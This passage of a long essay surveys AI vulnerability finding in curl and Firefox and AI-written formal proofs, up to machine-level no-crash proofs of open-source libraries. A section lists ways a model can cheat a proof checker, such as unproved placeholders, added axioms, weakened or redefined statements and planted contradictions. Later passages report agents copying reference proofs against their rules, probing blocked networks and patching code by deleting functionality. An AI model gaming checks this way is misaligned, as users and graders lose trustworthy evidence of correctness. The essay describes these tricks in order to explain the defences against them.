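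In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Anthropic's dashboard shows that reviewers confirm 94% of the findings they examine, but they count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when a maintainer would not bother to fix it. By that standard, 41 of the 45 curl findings, or 91%, were valid. Stenberg's team also has to decide whether a bug endangers anyone, which meant assessing all 45 findings to identify the five vulnerabilities.

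A patch then has to reach users. Thousands of Windows programs install their own copy of curl's library, and Stenberg describes having to tell a large US power company that his team could not update the old copy on its machines. Only the maker of the program that installed it could.

Delays like this do more harm as exploits become easier to write. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits for it. "Reproduced" suggests that most of the flaws were already known, but a known flaw is still dangerous on any machine that lacks the fix. A fix can also be a clue to other flaws, and Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces one, researchers with AI tools immediately search for similar mistakes nearby.

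Organisations that fix their own code do much better at patching. Anthropic's commercial customers used its tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks in the spring, and Mozilla has shortened Firefox's release cycle since September. So patching seems to fall behind mainly in open-source projects with few maintainers, which are also the projects least able to pay for proofs.

### Two readings of 423 fixes

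Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Galois cites this increase as evidence that defenders would lose a contest with attackers over who searches harder for bugs. It calls the process of proving a system correct "the last patch you need".

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws the opposite conclusion from the same work. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) Until recently, skilled people could find flaws that automated tools missed, which favoured attackers because they could spend months of expert time on a single flaw while defenders had to cover everything. Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't, so defenders can now search the whole codebase at little cost. It also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and infers that later models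 won't uncover entirely new kinds, because Firefox was designed in modules that people can reason about. The post concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

If Mozilla is right, cheap bug finding could make proofs worth less. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, though they expect a rough transition. They point out that people once worried fuzzing would help attackers, but it became a standard defensive tool.

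Mozilla, like Galois, has something to gain from its conclusion, since it wants people to trust its browser. They disagree about whether "finite" means that a team can actually finish.

One detail in Mozilla's account supports part of Galois' case. In earlier years, researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox (the barrier that confines code from web pages) by the same general route, so Mozilla changed the design to block that route instead of fixing each instance. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers describe reading the model's logs and finding many attempts to use that route, all of which failed. Ruling out the whole class of flaw worked better than patching, but it took a design change, which is usually far less work than a proof. This suggests that the value of proofs should be judged against easier ways of removing classes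 of flaws, as well as against search.

### Whether repeated searches run dry

If the flaws are running out, later searches should find fewer of them. In Firefox, they were still finding plenty in the autumn.

- An early collaboration with Anthropic, using Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.
- Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high.
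- Firefox 159, in October, had 167 security fixes, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes to searches with OpenAI's tools.
- In November OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla rated high. Some of these may be among the 167.

I would not read the last three figures as a decline, because the models and budgets changed each time, Firefox now releases more often, and Mozilla has changed how it publishes flaws. The list does show that a search with one model is weak evidence of what the next model will find. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two releases earlier, though Mozilla had also improved the software around the model in the meantime.

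The evidence from curl is more informative, because so many people had already searched its code for flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl in the spring, it reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could. That may be true, but other searchers kept finding more. In mid-June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* told the project's mailing list that 18 confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week before. The maintainers fixed nine flaws in one later release and 22 in the October one. By November they had confirmed 81 in 2026.

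Most of these were minor. Stenberg complains that AI tools try combinations of options that nobody would ever use, and the maintainers have raised the bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Serious flaws may be running out, but one of the 22 in October was among the worst in curl for a long time, and only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high. Curl is heavily audited, which makes it the most favourable case for Mozilla's argument, yet a serious flaw still turned up after months of AI searches. Either those searches missed it or someone had introduced it recently.

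New code is the other difficulty for the finite-bugs argument. A codebase has a finite number of flaws today, but developers add more. Suppose they introduce *b* flaws a month, and that each month the team finds and fixes a share *d* of all those present. The number of flaws stops changing when additions equal removals, so that

*b* = *d* × *N*, or *N* = *b* / *d*.

In an invented example, a codebase gains 10 flaws a month and its team removes 20% of those present each month, so the total settles at 50. If better search raises the share removed to 50%, the total settles at 20. It would reach zero between releases only if the team caught every flaw before release. Because *d* counts only flaws that are fixed, finding flaws faster doesn't help a team like curl's that already has more reports than it can handle.

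AI also affects *b*. Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, codebases may grow beyond human understanding, and the complexity of bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Code is becoming cheap to produce. Stenberg describes a project in which AI agents rewrote curl in Rust in a little over three weeks, reportedly for $8,600. By his count, they turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. During those weeks, the original project merged about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks.

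### When a proof is worth its price

A proof competes with searching and patching, so its value is whatever it saves beyond what they already achieve. Consider a piece of software that will be in use for *T* years. Let *q* be the expected number of successful attacks per year through the kind of flaw the proof would exclude, given the searching and patching that happens anyway. Let *L* be the average loss from such an attack, and *A* the yearly cost of finding and fixing those flaws without a proof. If the proof costs *P* to write and *M* a year to maintain, it is worth having when

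*T* × (*q* × *L* + *A*) > *P* + *T* × *M*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A library will be in use for five years, and a successful attack costs its users $2 million on average. A proof costs $400,000 plus $20,000 a year, so the right-hand side is $500,000.

| Situation | Attacks per year (*q*) | Yearly cost of finding and fixing (*A*) | Left-hand side | Is the proof worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
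| Before AI bug finding | 0.01 | $10,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Attackers gain more than defenders | 0.05 | $50,000 | $750,000 | Yes |
| Defenders search first | 0.01 | $60,000 | $400,000 | No |

AI bug finding raises the value of the proof in the last two rows, because searching for bugs is expensive to keep up even when it succeeds as a defence. But at this price the proof is worth it only in the row that Galois expects. If AI cut the cost of writing the proof to $100,000, the right-hand side would fall to $200,000, and the proof would be worth it in Mozilla's row as well. So if proofs become cheap enough, the argument for verification doesn't depend on Galois being right about patching.

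Only flaws that the proof excludes count towards *q* and *A*, and in some software these are a small share of all flaws. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 confirmed flaws this year, or 17%. A proof of memory safety for the C code would presumably have excluded about the same ones. Excluding the other 67 would have required proofs of more specific requirements, which somebody would first have had to write down. The 14 included the serious flaw from October, so the share of harm prevented could be higher than 17%.

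The inequality also combines costs that fall on different people. The losses from attacks still fall mostly on users, as Kleppmann observed, but the work of handling reports falls on maintainers. The flood of reports therefore gives maintainers their own reason to want proofs, provided that a proof lets them quickly dismiss a whole category of reports. It is more doubtful that users will pay. During the July pause, curl's maintainers kept serving customers with support contracts, which might have led worried companies to buy one. None did, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

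## How language models write proofs

If proofs become easy enough to produce, they are worth having even for software that defenders already search thoroughly for vulnerabilities. This depends on premise 3, that AI can write the proofs and a proof checker rejects invalid ones. Most measurements of AI proof writing so far cover single proofs and small programs.

### The loop between model and checker

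A language model on its own produces text that resembles a proof. It becomes useful when it can run the checker, read the reply and try again. Here is the array function `read_at` rewritten in Lean, with the second clause of its specification as a theorem:

```lean
def readAt (a : Array Int) (i : Nat) (fallback : Int) : Int :=
  if h : i < a.size then a[i] else fallback

theorem readAt_outside (a : Array Int) (i : Nat) (fallback : Int)
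    (h : a.size ≤ i) : readAt a i fallback = fallback := by
  sorry
```

The theorem is that the function returns the fallback if the position is at or beyond the end of the array. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the model has to replace it.

Suppose the model first writes two steps: `unfold readAt`, which replaces the function's name with its definition, and `split`, which treats the two branches of the `if` separately. Lean rejects this as unfinished and returns the goals that remain. Without the lines that only declare variables, the awkward one is:

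```
h : a.size ≤ i
h✝ : i < a.size
⊢ a[i] = fallback
```

The first two lines are facts that the proof may use, and the line marked ⊢ is what it still has to show. The goal looks hopeless, because nothing here says what `a[i]` is. But the two facts contradict each other, so this branch never runs, and a proof may conclude anything from a contradiction. The model revises the proof to hand every remaining goal to `omega`, Lean's procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which finds the contradiction:

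```lean
  unfold readAt
  split <;> omega
```

Lean accepts this. A current model would probably get it right the first time, but harder proofs take more rounds. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026), an AI agent proved 672 university competition problems in Lean. The median proof took 7 compilations and the longest took 56.

Models often cite theorems that don't exist. If the model had written `exact Array.read_past_end a i h`, Lean would have rejected it because no theorem has that name, and the model would have wasted one attempt. An invented step does no other harm as long as the statement being proved stays fixed and the checker has no bug.

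To prove a larger theorem, the model first breaks it into lemmas with placeholder proofs, then proves the lemmas one at a time. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how an AI prover called Aleph handled a function in a cryptographic library that chooses the smallest of several limits. Aleph first proved a helper lemma stating that the smaller of two numbers is never larger than the second. It then worked through the function's subtractions and branches until it only had to apply that lemma.

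Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports how much splitting the work matters. The company had AI agents translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones. When a model had to translate a statement and all its dependencies at once, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The company then gave the models the finished dependencies, so that each task covered only one new statement.

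### Annotations and full proofs

An automated verifier asks the model for less text. This method, which follows an example from the Dafny project, finds the largest whole number whose square is at most N:

```
method Root(N: nat) returns (k: nat)
  ensures k*k <= N && N < (k+1)*(k+1)
{
  k := 0;
  while N >= (k+1)*(k+1)
    invariant k*k <= N
  {
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which Dafny's solver cannot prove without the `invariant` line. The invariant holds at the start because 0 is at most N, and each pass preserves it because the loop continues only while the next square is at most N. When the loop stops, the next square is larger than N. This and the invariant together make up the specification. In Lean, someone would also have to write out those steps. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean,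 draws the same contrast between hints for a solver and a script of proof steps.

The Dafny project's tool asks a model for five candidate annotations, tries each one wherever the syntax allows, and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 16% of 83 test programs this way, and 51% after extra training. A wrong suggestion does no harm because Dafny fails to prove it.

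In 2025 models did much better with Dafny, an automated verifier, than with Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on vericoding, which means writing a program together with its proof from a formal specification. On tasks from the Verina benchmark, the best model succeeded on 76% in Dafny and 31% in Verus, another automated verifier. In Lean, nine models together solved only about 25%.

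But the uninformative errors of automated verifiers can also stop a model from finishing a proof. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave the same agent the same 30-minute task with Rocq and with Dafny, and it finished only with Rocq. Dafny's solver kept running out of time without indicating the cause, so the agent tried one variation after another. Rocq showed which goal remained open. This is weak evidence because each tool was run only once, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* similarly reports that the strictness that makes Lean arduous for people gives an agent detailed feedback. If that is right, the labour that has traditionally put people off proof assistants matters less when a model does the work, and the user also gets a smaller trusted base.

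### Automation without a language model

Some of the savings don't require a language model. *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Spoq2, a tool that proves security properties of unmodified C code. The paper applies it to four pieces of system software, including a newer version of SeKVM and Arm's monitor for confidential virtual machines.

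A typical property is that secrets do not leak, meaning that if two runs of the system differ only in secret data, an outsider sees the same thing in both. Proving this about whole runs is hard, so Spoq2 treats the two runs as one combined system and checks, one path through the code at a time, that every operation keeps the outsider's two views identical. Before it calls the logic solver, it discards paths and data that cannot affect the property. For Arm's monitor, this pruning and Spoq2's other optimisations removed 73% of the proof goals.

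The runs took between 40 seconds and a little over four hours. People still wrote 1,300 to 2,000 lines for each system, mostly to describe the machine's registers and memory. That was about 80% fewer lines than earlier projects had needed for Arm's monitor and for SeKVM, and 13% fewer for the simplest of the four systems, where the earlier tool was already highly automated. Nobody had verified the remaining system before. The work also exposed two bugs in SeKVM, which its developers confirmed.

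Revising the invariants was the most laborious part, and it took weeks and a deep understanding of both the systems and the logic. Yang and colleagues proved that the systems keep their users' data separate, which is a weaker property than functional correctness. Users of Spoq2 have to trust its own proof checker as well as the solver.

### Ways to cheat a checker

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this is the theorem the user asked for. A model trying to remove an error can change the theorem in several ways.

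| What the model does | Why Lean accepts it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a lemma as `sorry` | Lean only gives a warning | A search for placeholders, or Lean's list of the assumptions behind a theorem |
| Adds an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof | Lean allows any axiom | Comparing that list with the three standard axioms |
| Weakens the statement | The proof of the weaker statement is valid | Comparing the statement with a frozen copy |
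| Redefines a word that the statement uses | The statement's text has not changed | Comparing definitions as well as text, or banning new names that hide old ones |
| Attaches other code to the proved function | The proof is about the definition, but the computer runs the replacement | Banning the markers that do this |

A model could weaken `readAt_outside` by adding the condition `i < a.size`. No position satisfies both conditions, so the theorem would be true only because it applies to nothing. Lwin gives an example of redefinition using `IsGreatest` from Lean's mathematical library, which means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If a model redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem that uses it reads exactly as before but is much easier to prove.

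Theorem Labs had to guard against a subtler problem, in which a model introduces a contradiction and can then prove anything from it. For example, if the original text assumes that the real numbers exist without constructing them, a model could define them as an empty set while keeping the assumption that they are not empty.

Careful projects combine these mechanical checks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) copies only the parts the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project before grading it. Lwin also has a second instance of the model recompile each proof and look for tricks without seeing how the first instance worked. Both instances are from the same model family, so they may miss the same things.

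Under those conditions, added axioms seem to be rare. Lwin audited solutions to 100 software tasks and found no axioms added by an agent. But 12 of the tasks could inherit unfinished lemmas or non-standard axioms from their source projects, so a model could solve all 100 under the benchmark's rules but only 88 under the stricter standard.

A more common problem was copying answers. In some early runs, agents found the reference proofs on disk or online and submitted nearly identical ones, even though their settings prohibited this. Lwin then blocked network access. While testing another team's agent on the same tasks, Lwin logged 425 attempts to reach public code-hosting sites, all unsuccessful. Because a copied proof is still a proof, copying matters for benchmark scores but hardly at all for somebody who just wants verified code.

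All of these defences require a person to fix the statement in advance. When the model also writes the specification, there is no fixed copy to compare it with.

### How the scores moved

In March 2025, Shefer, Engel and colleagues had models write verified code in Dafny, Verus and Nagini, a verifier for Python (*Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*). Simon Willison, commenting on Kleppmann's forecast, described Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results as promising in all three. Scores have since risen considerably.

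| Benchmark | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Restore missing annotations | 68% (2024) | 89% (2025) |
| Verina, 189 tasks in Lean | Write a program and its proof | 25% (2025, nine models pooled) | 96% (May 2026) |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks in Lean | Write the specification, program and proof | 1 task (2025) | 59 tasks (May 2026) |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | Prove a lemma from an existing project | 65 tasks (early 2026) | 100 tasks (October 2026) |
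| Vero, 43 projects in Lean | Write a whole project's code and prove every specification | none | 27 projects (August 2026) |

The DafnyBench figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which also reports about 96% for all the tested models together.

Results on Verina depend heavily on the loop around the model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) re-ran 423 Lean tasks from Verina and two other sets. With the 2025 set-up, which gave a model five attempts and no memory beyond its last failure, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%. When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, keep the whole conversation and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60% within ten calls and 95% within fifty. Weaker models gained less, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solving only 25% within fifty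 calls.

Scores on the same benchmark depend heavily on the set-up. *P³* (2026) reports Verina scores from 59% to 75% across models and methods. Lwin ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two agent programs without extra tools, and it solved 93 of the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks in one and 67 in the other.

The CLEVER score is low mainly because of flaws in the benchmark. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. On tasks with sound premises, the best agent succeeded up to 96% of the time. Verina's weakness is that its specifications don't limit running time, so an agent can satisfy them with a program that would take exponentially long to run, as *P³* notes.

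The cheapest perfect score on the VeriSoftBench subset, which is a fifth of the full benchmark, cost $62, or 62 cents a lemma. People had already written each lemma's statement and the surrounding definitions.

Vero is closer to what a real project needs, because one unproved specification fails the whole project, and its 43 projects have 2,705 specifications in total. On ten of the projects, every model tested failed. Ye and colleagues let the agents write the code as well as the proofs. On some projects, an agent replaced an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, but on harder ones, its rewrites broke proofs that it had already finished elsewhere.

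### Small projects: time, money and outcome

In a 2025 trial, Galois used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to formalise in Lean a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs. A researcher who had co-written the paper acted as project manager and avoided writing any Lean. The agent completed about half of the plan, in 2,535 lines, and the researcher judged that this took much longer than doing it by hand. Most errors were easy to fix. Rare misunderstandings that caused no error message were more serious, because the agent wrote them into its comments and later relied on those comments.

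By February 2026, one expert could produce a long proof without writing any of its code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a 7,800-line proof completed in four days. The developer gave Claude Opus 4.6 a finished proof about one compiler step and asked it to prove a related step correct by the same technique. The model sometimes worked unattended for many hours. The developer chose which part to tackle next and explained the reasoning in plain language the few times the model got stuck. The developer paid for the model through a monthly subscription. The finished proof surely helped as a template, so this is weak evidence of how a model would do on a proof with no precedent.

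Theorem Labs also reported its textbook translation in February. The agents finished 97% of the statements without help. Six very hard ones blocked the rest until a person solved them in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the remainder. The company calls this a 350-fold saving over doing the work by hand, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years based on the historical pace of verification projects. The 15 hours exclude the work of building the system that generated and graded the tasks. The company did not publish its computing costs, though the models wrote about 8.5 million lines to produce a translation and proofs of roughly 240,000 lines.

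Fang and Xiong's project was the quickest. Their agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, built an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design in 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, and a separate tool converted the program part into C++. The result passed 265 generated tests and ran for 12 hours of fuzzing without a crash. Nobody intervened after the start, so nobody reviewed the specifications, and the agent proved properties it had derived itself from the processor manual.

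zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a similar project, in which agents write RISC-V assembly code together with Lean proofs while the developer approves changes from a phone. The developer says that the agents do make mistakes, but notice them when a proof gets stuck.

Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes the clearest failure. The theorem, from a programming language research project, was that two models of borrowed memory in Rust continue to match as a program runs. Claude quickly proved most of the cases. It spent four days and more than 3,000 compilations on the last one, and left five lemmas unproved. A student then finished the proof in two days.

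### What the failures had in common

The Fiducia proof described a program's memory as a value with two holes in it, and moving a value destroyed that structure. Claude tried to work around this with different inductions, then with a lemma that it rephrased at least a dozen times, then by listing every case. On the fourth attempt, it found the right idea, describing memory by paths instead of holes. It wrote about 1,000 lines of useful groundwork but could not connect the new description to the old one. The student kept the groundwork and simplified that connection.

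The other failures are similar. Galois' agent tended to repeat itself without making progress when a change affected the whole project, such as redefining a central type. The unsolved projects in Vero mostly involve invariants that span several modules, and the agents worked on each specification separately instead of building a shared set of lemmas. Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers reliably handled branches and simple arithmetic, but people still had to find the loop invariants and choose the right algebraic facts.

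In each case the proof needed a new idea that would affect many parts of it. The checker's feedback doesn't help much with finding one, because an error message identifies the step that failed but can't show that the whole plan is wrong. That limits how much AI could reduce the work on a system like seL4, where much of the proof effort went into invariants.

It is also hard to know when to give up on a proof. The Fiducia account recommends stopping after a day and $500 without progress, which would have saved about $2,500. But in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers after twenty calls and 54 after fifty, so stopping at twenty would have lost 34 proofs. The paper suggests that the model may have spent its early calls committed to a bad strategy. It tested a version in which one model sent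 out several others in different directions, but this solved 68% of the 423 tasks, against 95% for the plain loop.

Most of these failures involve models from before the summer of 2026, and models have since become able to prove more. Lwin reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a Lean proof of about 28,600 lines, showing among other things that every computation in a small logical language eventually stops. A person gave it strategic guidance, much as the compiler developer had done in February.

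## Proving that existing libraries do not crash

In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, the company that had earlier run the textbook translation from Rocq to Lean, reported a much larger test of AI proof writing than any of these. Working in Rocq, Claude proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries never crash. All of the libraries are in the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, so people depend on them and fuzzers had already been testing them. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The work took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz-test entry points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*), about 3% of the roughly 7,000 on which Carlini and colleagues had tested how well Anthropic's models find bugs.

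### From a fuzz target to a theorem

A fuzz target for OSS-Fuzz has a fixed form. It is a function that receives a block of bytes and its length, and does something with the library. Here is one for `read_at`:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    int a[16];
    size_t i;
    if (size < sizeof a + sizeof i)
        return 0;
    memcpy(a, data, sizeof a);
    memcpy(&i, data + sizeof a, sizeof i);
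    int r = read_at(a, 16, i, -1);
    if (i >= 16)
        assert(r == -1);
    return 0;
}
```

It uses the first 64 bytes of the input as an array of 16 numbers and the next 8 bytes as the position. The `assert` line stops the program if `read_at` returns anything but the fallback for a position outside the array. With the typo `i <= n`, only position 16 goes wrong, and a fuzzer that chose those 8 bytes blindly would have a chance of one in 2^64 per attempt. (Real fuzzers watch what the program does with its input and would do much better.)

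Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and Theorem turn such a target into a theorem. They compile the target and the library into one program, *B*, and a tool then generates the statement to prove. Simplified, it is:

for every input *d* smaller than 64 MB, and every *e* in *E*, run(*B*, *d*, *e*) exits normally.

Here *E* contains everything the program's environment might do, such as placing its data at different memory addresses. A crash, a memory error or a failed assertion would make the statement false. So would an endless loop, because the program would never exit. A very slow program would still satisfy the statement, which sets no time limit.

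The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them.

An ordinary program often keeps running after a memory error, so Anthropic and Theorem compile C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, two tools that OSS-Fuzz already uses. These tools add checks that stop the program immediately if it makes an invalid memory access or performs an operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined. To prove that the program always exits normally, Claude has to prove that none of these checks ever fails.

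The theorem is therefore only as strong as the checks. For example, AddressSanitizer can miss an invalid access that lands inside another valid object. Also, most people run libraries without the checks, because the checks slow programs down. Lim and colleagues mention that the proofs can also show that different builds of a program behave alike, which might extend the guarantee to a build without the checks.

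### Why the proofs are about machine code

Most of the projects in the previous sections proved properties of source code or a translation of it. Anthropic and Theorem worked on the compiled program, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Their approach also requires no formal model of C and, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out, no rewriting of the library in a language designed for verification.

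The processor is RISC-V, an open design with a small and regular set of instructions. A compiler might turn `read_at` into this:

```
read_at:
    bgeu  a2, a1, outside    # if i >= n, go to "outside"
    slli  a2, a2, 2          # i = 4 * i
    add   a0, a0, a2         # address of a[i]
    lw    a0, 0(a0)          # load the number stored there
    ret
outside:
    mv    a0, a3             # take the fallback
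    ret
```

A formal model of a processor describes the machine's state, which consists of its registers (the few dozen numbers it works with directly), its memory, and the address of the next instruction. The model defines how each kind of instruction changes that state. For example, `lw` copies four bytes from memory into a register. A proof about the program covers every sequence of states that can follow from the starting state.

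At this level the proof has to deal with details that C hides. The case `i < n` took one line in the proof about C. Here, the program multiplies `i` by 4 because each number takes up four bytes, and a register holds only 64 bits, so a large enough product would wrap around to a small, wrong number. The proof must rule this out, and it can because an array of `n` numbers takes up 4`n` bytes and has to fit in memory, so 4`i` is small enough too. A loop also needs an invariant, stated in terms of registers and memory addresses.

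The second part of the model describes the parts of Linux that a program with a single thread (one sequence of instructions) interacts with. Linux can respond to the same request in different ways, and the theorem has to hold for every response that the model allows. Each program also has a fixed memory limit.

The trusted base, which Lim and colleagues call small, includes the fuzz target, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq's checker, and the computer it runs on. All 239 proofs share the two models, so a mistake in either model could undermine all the proofs, and a careful review of both would improve confidence in them.

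### How long the proofs are

The 180 million lines average about 750,000 per entry point. A typical proof is somewhat shorter, at about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET. That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with seL4's 23 per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. The proof for a single entry point is about as long as all the proofs the seL4 team had accumulated by 2017.

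To see what this means for a particular library, take cJSON, which reads and writes the text format JSON. Its core has 4,002 lines of code by Lim and colleagues' count. If its proof has the typical length, the ratio is

600,000 / 4,002 ≈ 150 lines of proof per line of code.

Even that is probably too low, because the fuzz target calls only 6.5% of cJSON's public functions. The rest of the library may never run in the verified program, so the proof may cover far fewer than 4,002 lines.

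I think the ratio is so high for three main reasons, none of which means that cJSON is hard to verify. First, most of the 18,000 instructions in a typical program probably have little to do with the library. The program also contains its own copy of the C library (the standard routines for things like memory and text), startup code and all the added checks, and the proof has to cover whatever runs. Much of this is the same in every program, and Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs of shared code as future work. Second, working at machine level adds detail to the proofs. Third, Claude has little pressure to be brief, because its proofs only have to satisfy the checker and nobody has to read them, whereas a person who writes proofs by hand has good reasons to look for a short one.

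That last point makes the 180 million lines both less impressive and less alarming than they sound. People could not realistically have written a proof that long by hand, but a more skilful prover might have proved the same theorems in a small fraction of the lines.

### Bugs that blocked a proof

If a fuzz target can reach a bug that causes a crash, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. When Claude finds such a bug, it patches the library, the tool generates a new theorem from the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which Anthropic says had gone undetected for years.

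A prover that is allowed to change the program can cheat by removing functionality, because it is easy to prove that a program that does nothing does not crash. Suppose `read_at` has the typo `i <= n`. The correct fix is `i < n`, but a patch that deletes the array read and always returns the fallback also satisfies the theorem for the fuzz target above, including the assertion.

Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising patches in general and giving Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. For the honest patch, Claude could prove that the behaviour changes only when `i` equals `n`, the case that was broken. The dishonest patch changes the result for nearly every valid position, so no such proof is possible. The pipeline also logs all patches for people to audit.

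Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers are unlikely to find these because they rely on running enormous numbers of small inputs quickly. Suppose, for example, that a program reserves 100 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculates the total as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed about 4.29 billion. The total wraps around to almost zero only once the input passes 42.9 MB, and the program then reserves far too little memory.

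The 64 MB limit can exclude inputs that trigger a bug. In the same example, if the program reserved 50 bytes per byte of input, the total would wrap around only when the input reached 85.9 MB, so the theorem would be true despite the bug. Anthropic and Theorem can raise the limit, but they would then have to regenerate the theorem and redo the proof.

OpenNET names one of the vulnerabilities, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML documents. It also reports that Claude found logic errors, which are presumably mistakes that made an assertion fail.

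### Proofs of more than not crashing

Some fuzz targets already check for more than crashes. A typical target for a compression library compresses its input, decompresses the result, and deliberately crashes if that differs from the original input. Proving that the target never crashes then also proves that compression loses no data. It doesn't prove that the compressed data is smaller, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would pass.

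Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's copy of the zlib compression library conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This is a much stronger claim than that the library does not crash. But the standard is written in English, so it first had to be translated into a formal specification, a step that proofs based on fuzz targets avoid.

OpenNET also describes a newly generated interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of the programming language Python. Claude used the automated verifier Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard implementation, behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results matched for 99.95% of them. OpenNET says the remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

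These two projects are closer to what Apple and Microsoft did for cryptography than to the 239 no-crash proofs. They may not scale as easily, because each needs its own specification.

### What one fuzz target leaves out

A specification taken from a fuzz target covers only the way that target uses the library. The target for `read_at` always passes an array of 16 numbers and a fallback of -1. If `read_at` wrongly used -1 as the fallback whatever value the caller passed, the theorem would still be true.

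Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, who have worked on fuzzing for about a decade, consider this the main weakness of the study. They illustrate it with an invented library for reading data in pieces. A program opens a block of data, requests bytes any number of times, and closes the block. The library keeps track of how far the program has read. When a program requests more bytes than remain, the library should limit the request to the remaining bytes, but it mistakenly limits it to the block's total size.

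The library limits each read to the total size of the block instead of the number of bytes left, so the first read from a 64-byte block is always safe. If a program asks for 40 bytes, it gets bytes 0 to 39. If it asks for another 40, the library compares 40 with 64, leaves the request unchanged, and copies bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie outside the block. A typical fuzz target opens the data, reads once and closes it. Claude could correctly prove that this target does not crash, while an ordinary program that reads twice could trigger the bug.

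They instead prove that a different test program, which they call a verification harness, never crashes. The harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes", "read 40 bytes", "close", and carries them out in order. It skips any that would break the library's rules, for example reading before opening, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. Since the input can encode any legal sequence of calls, a proof that covers all inputs also covers every program that uses the library correctly.

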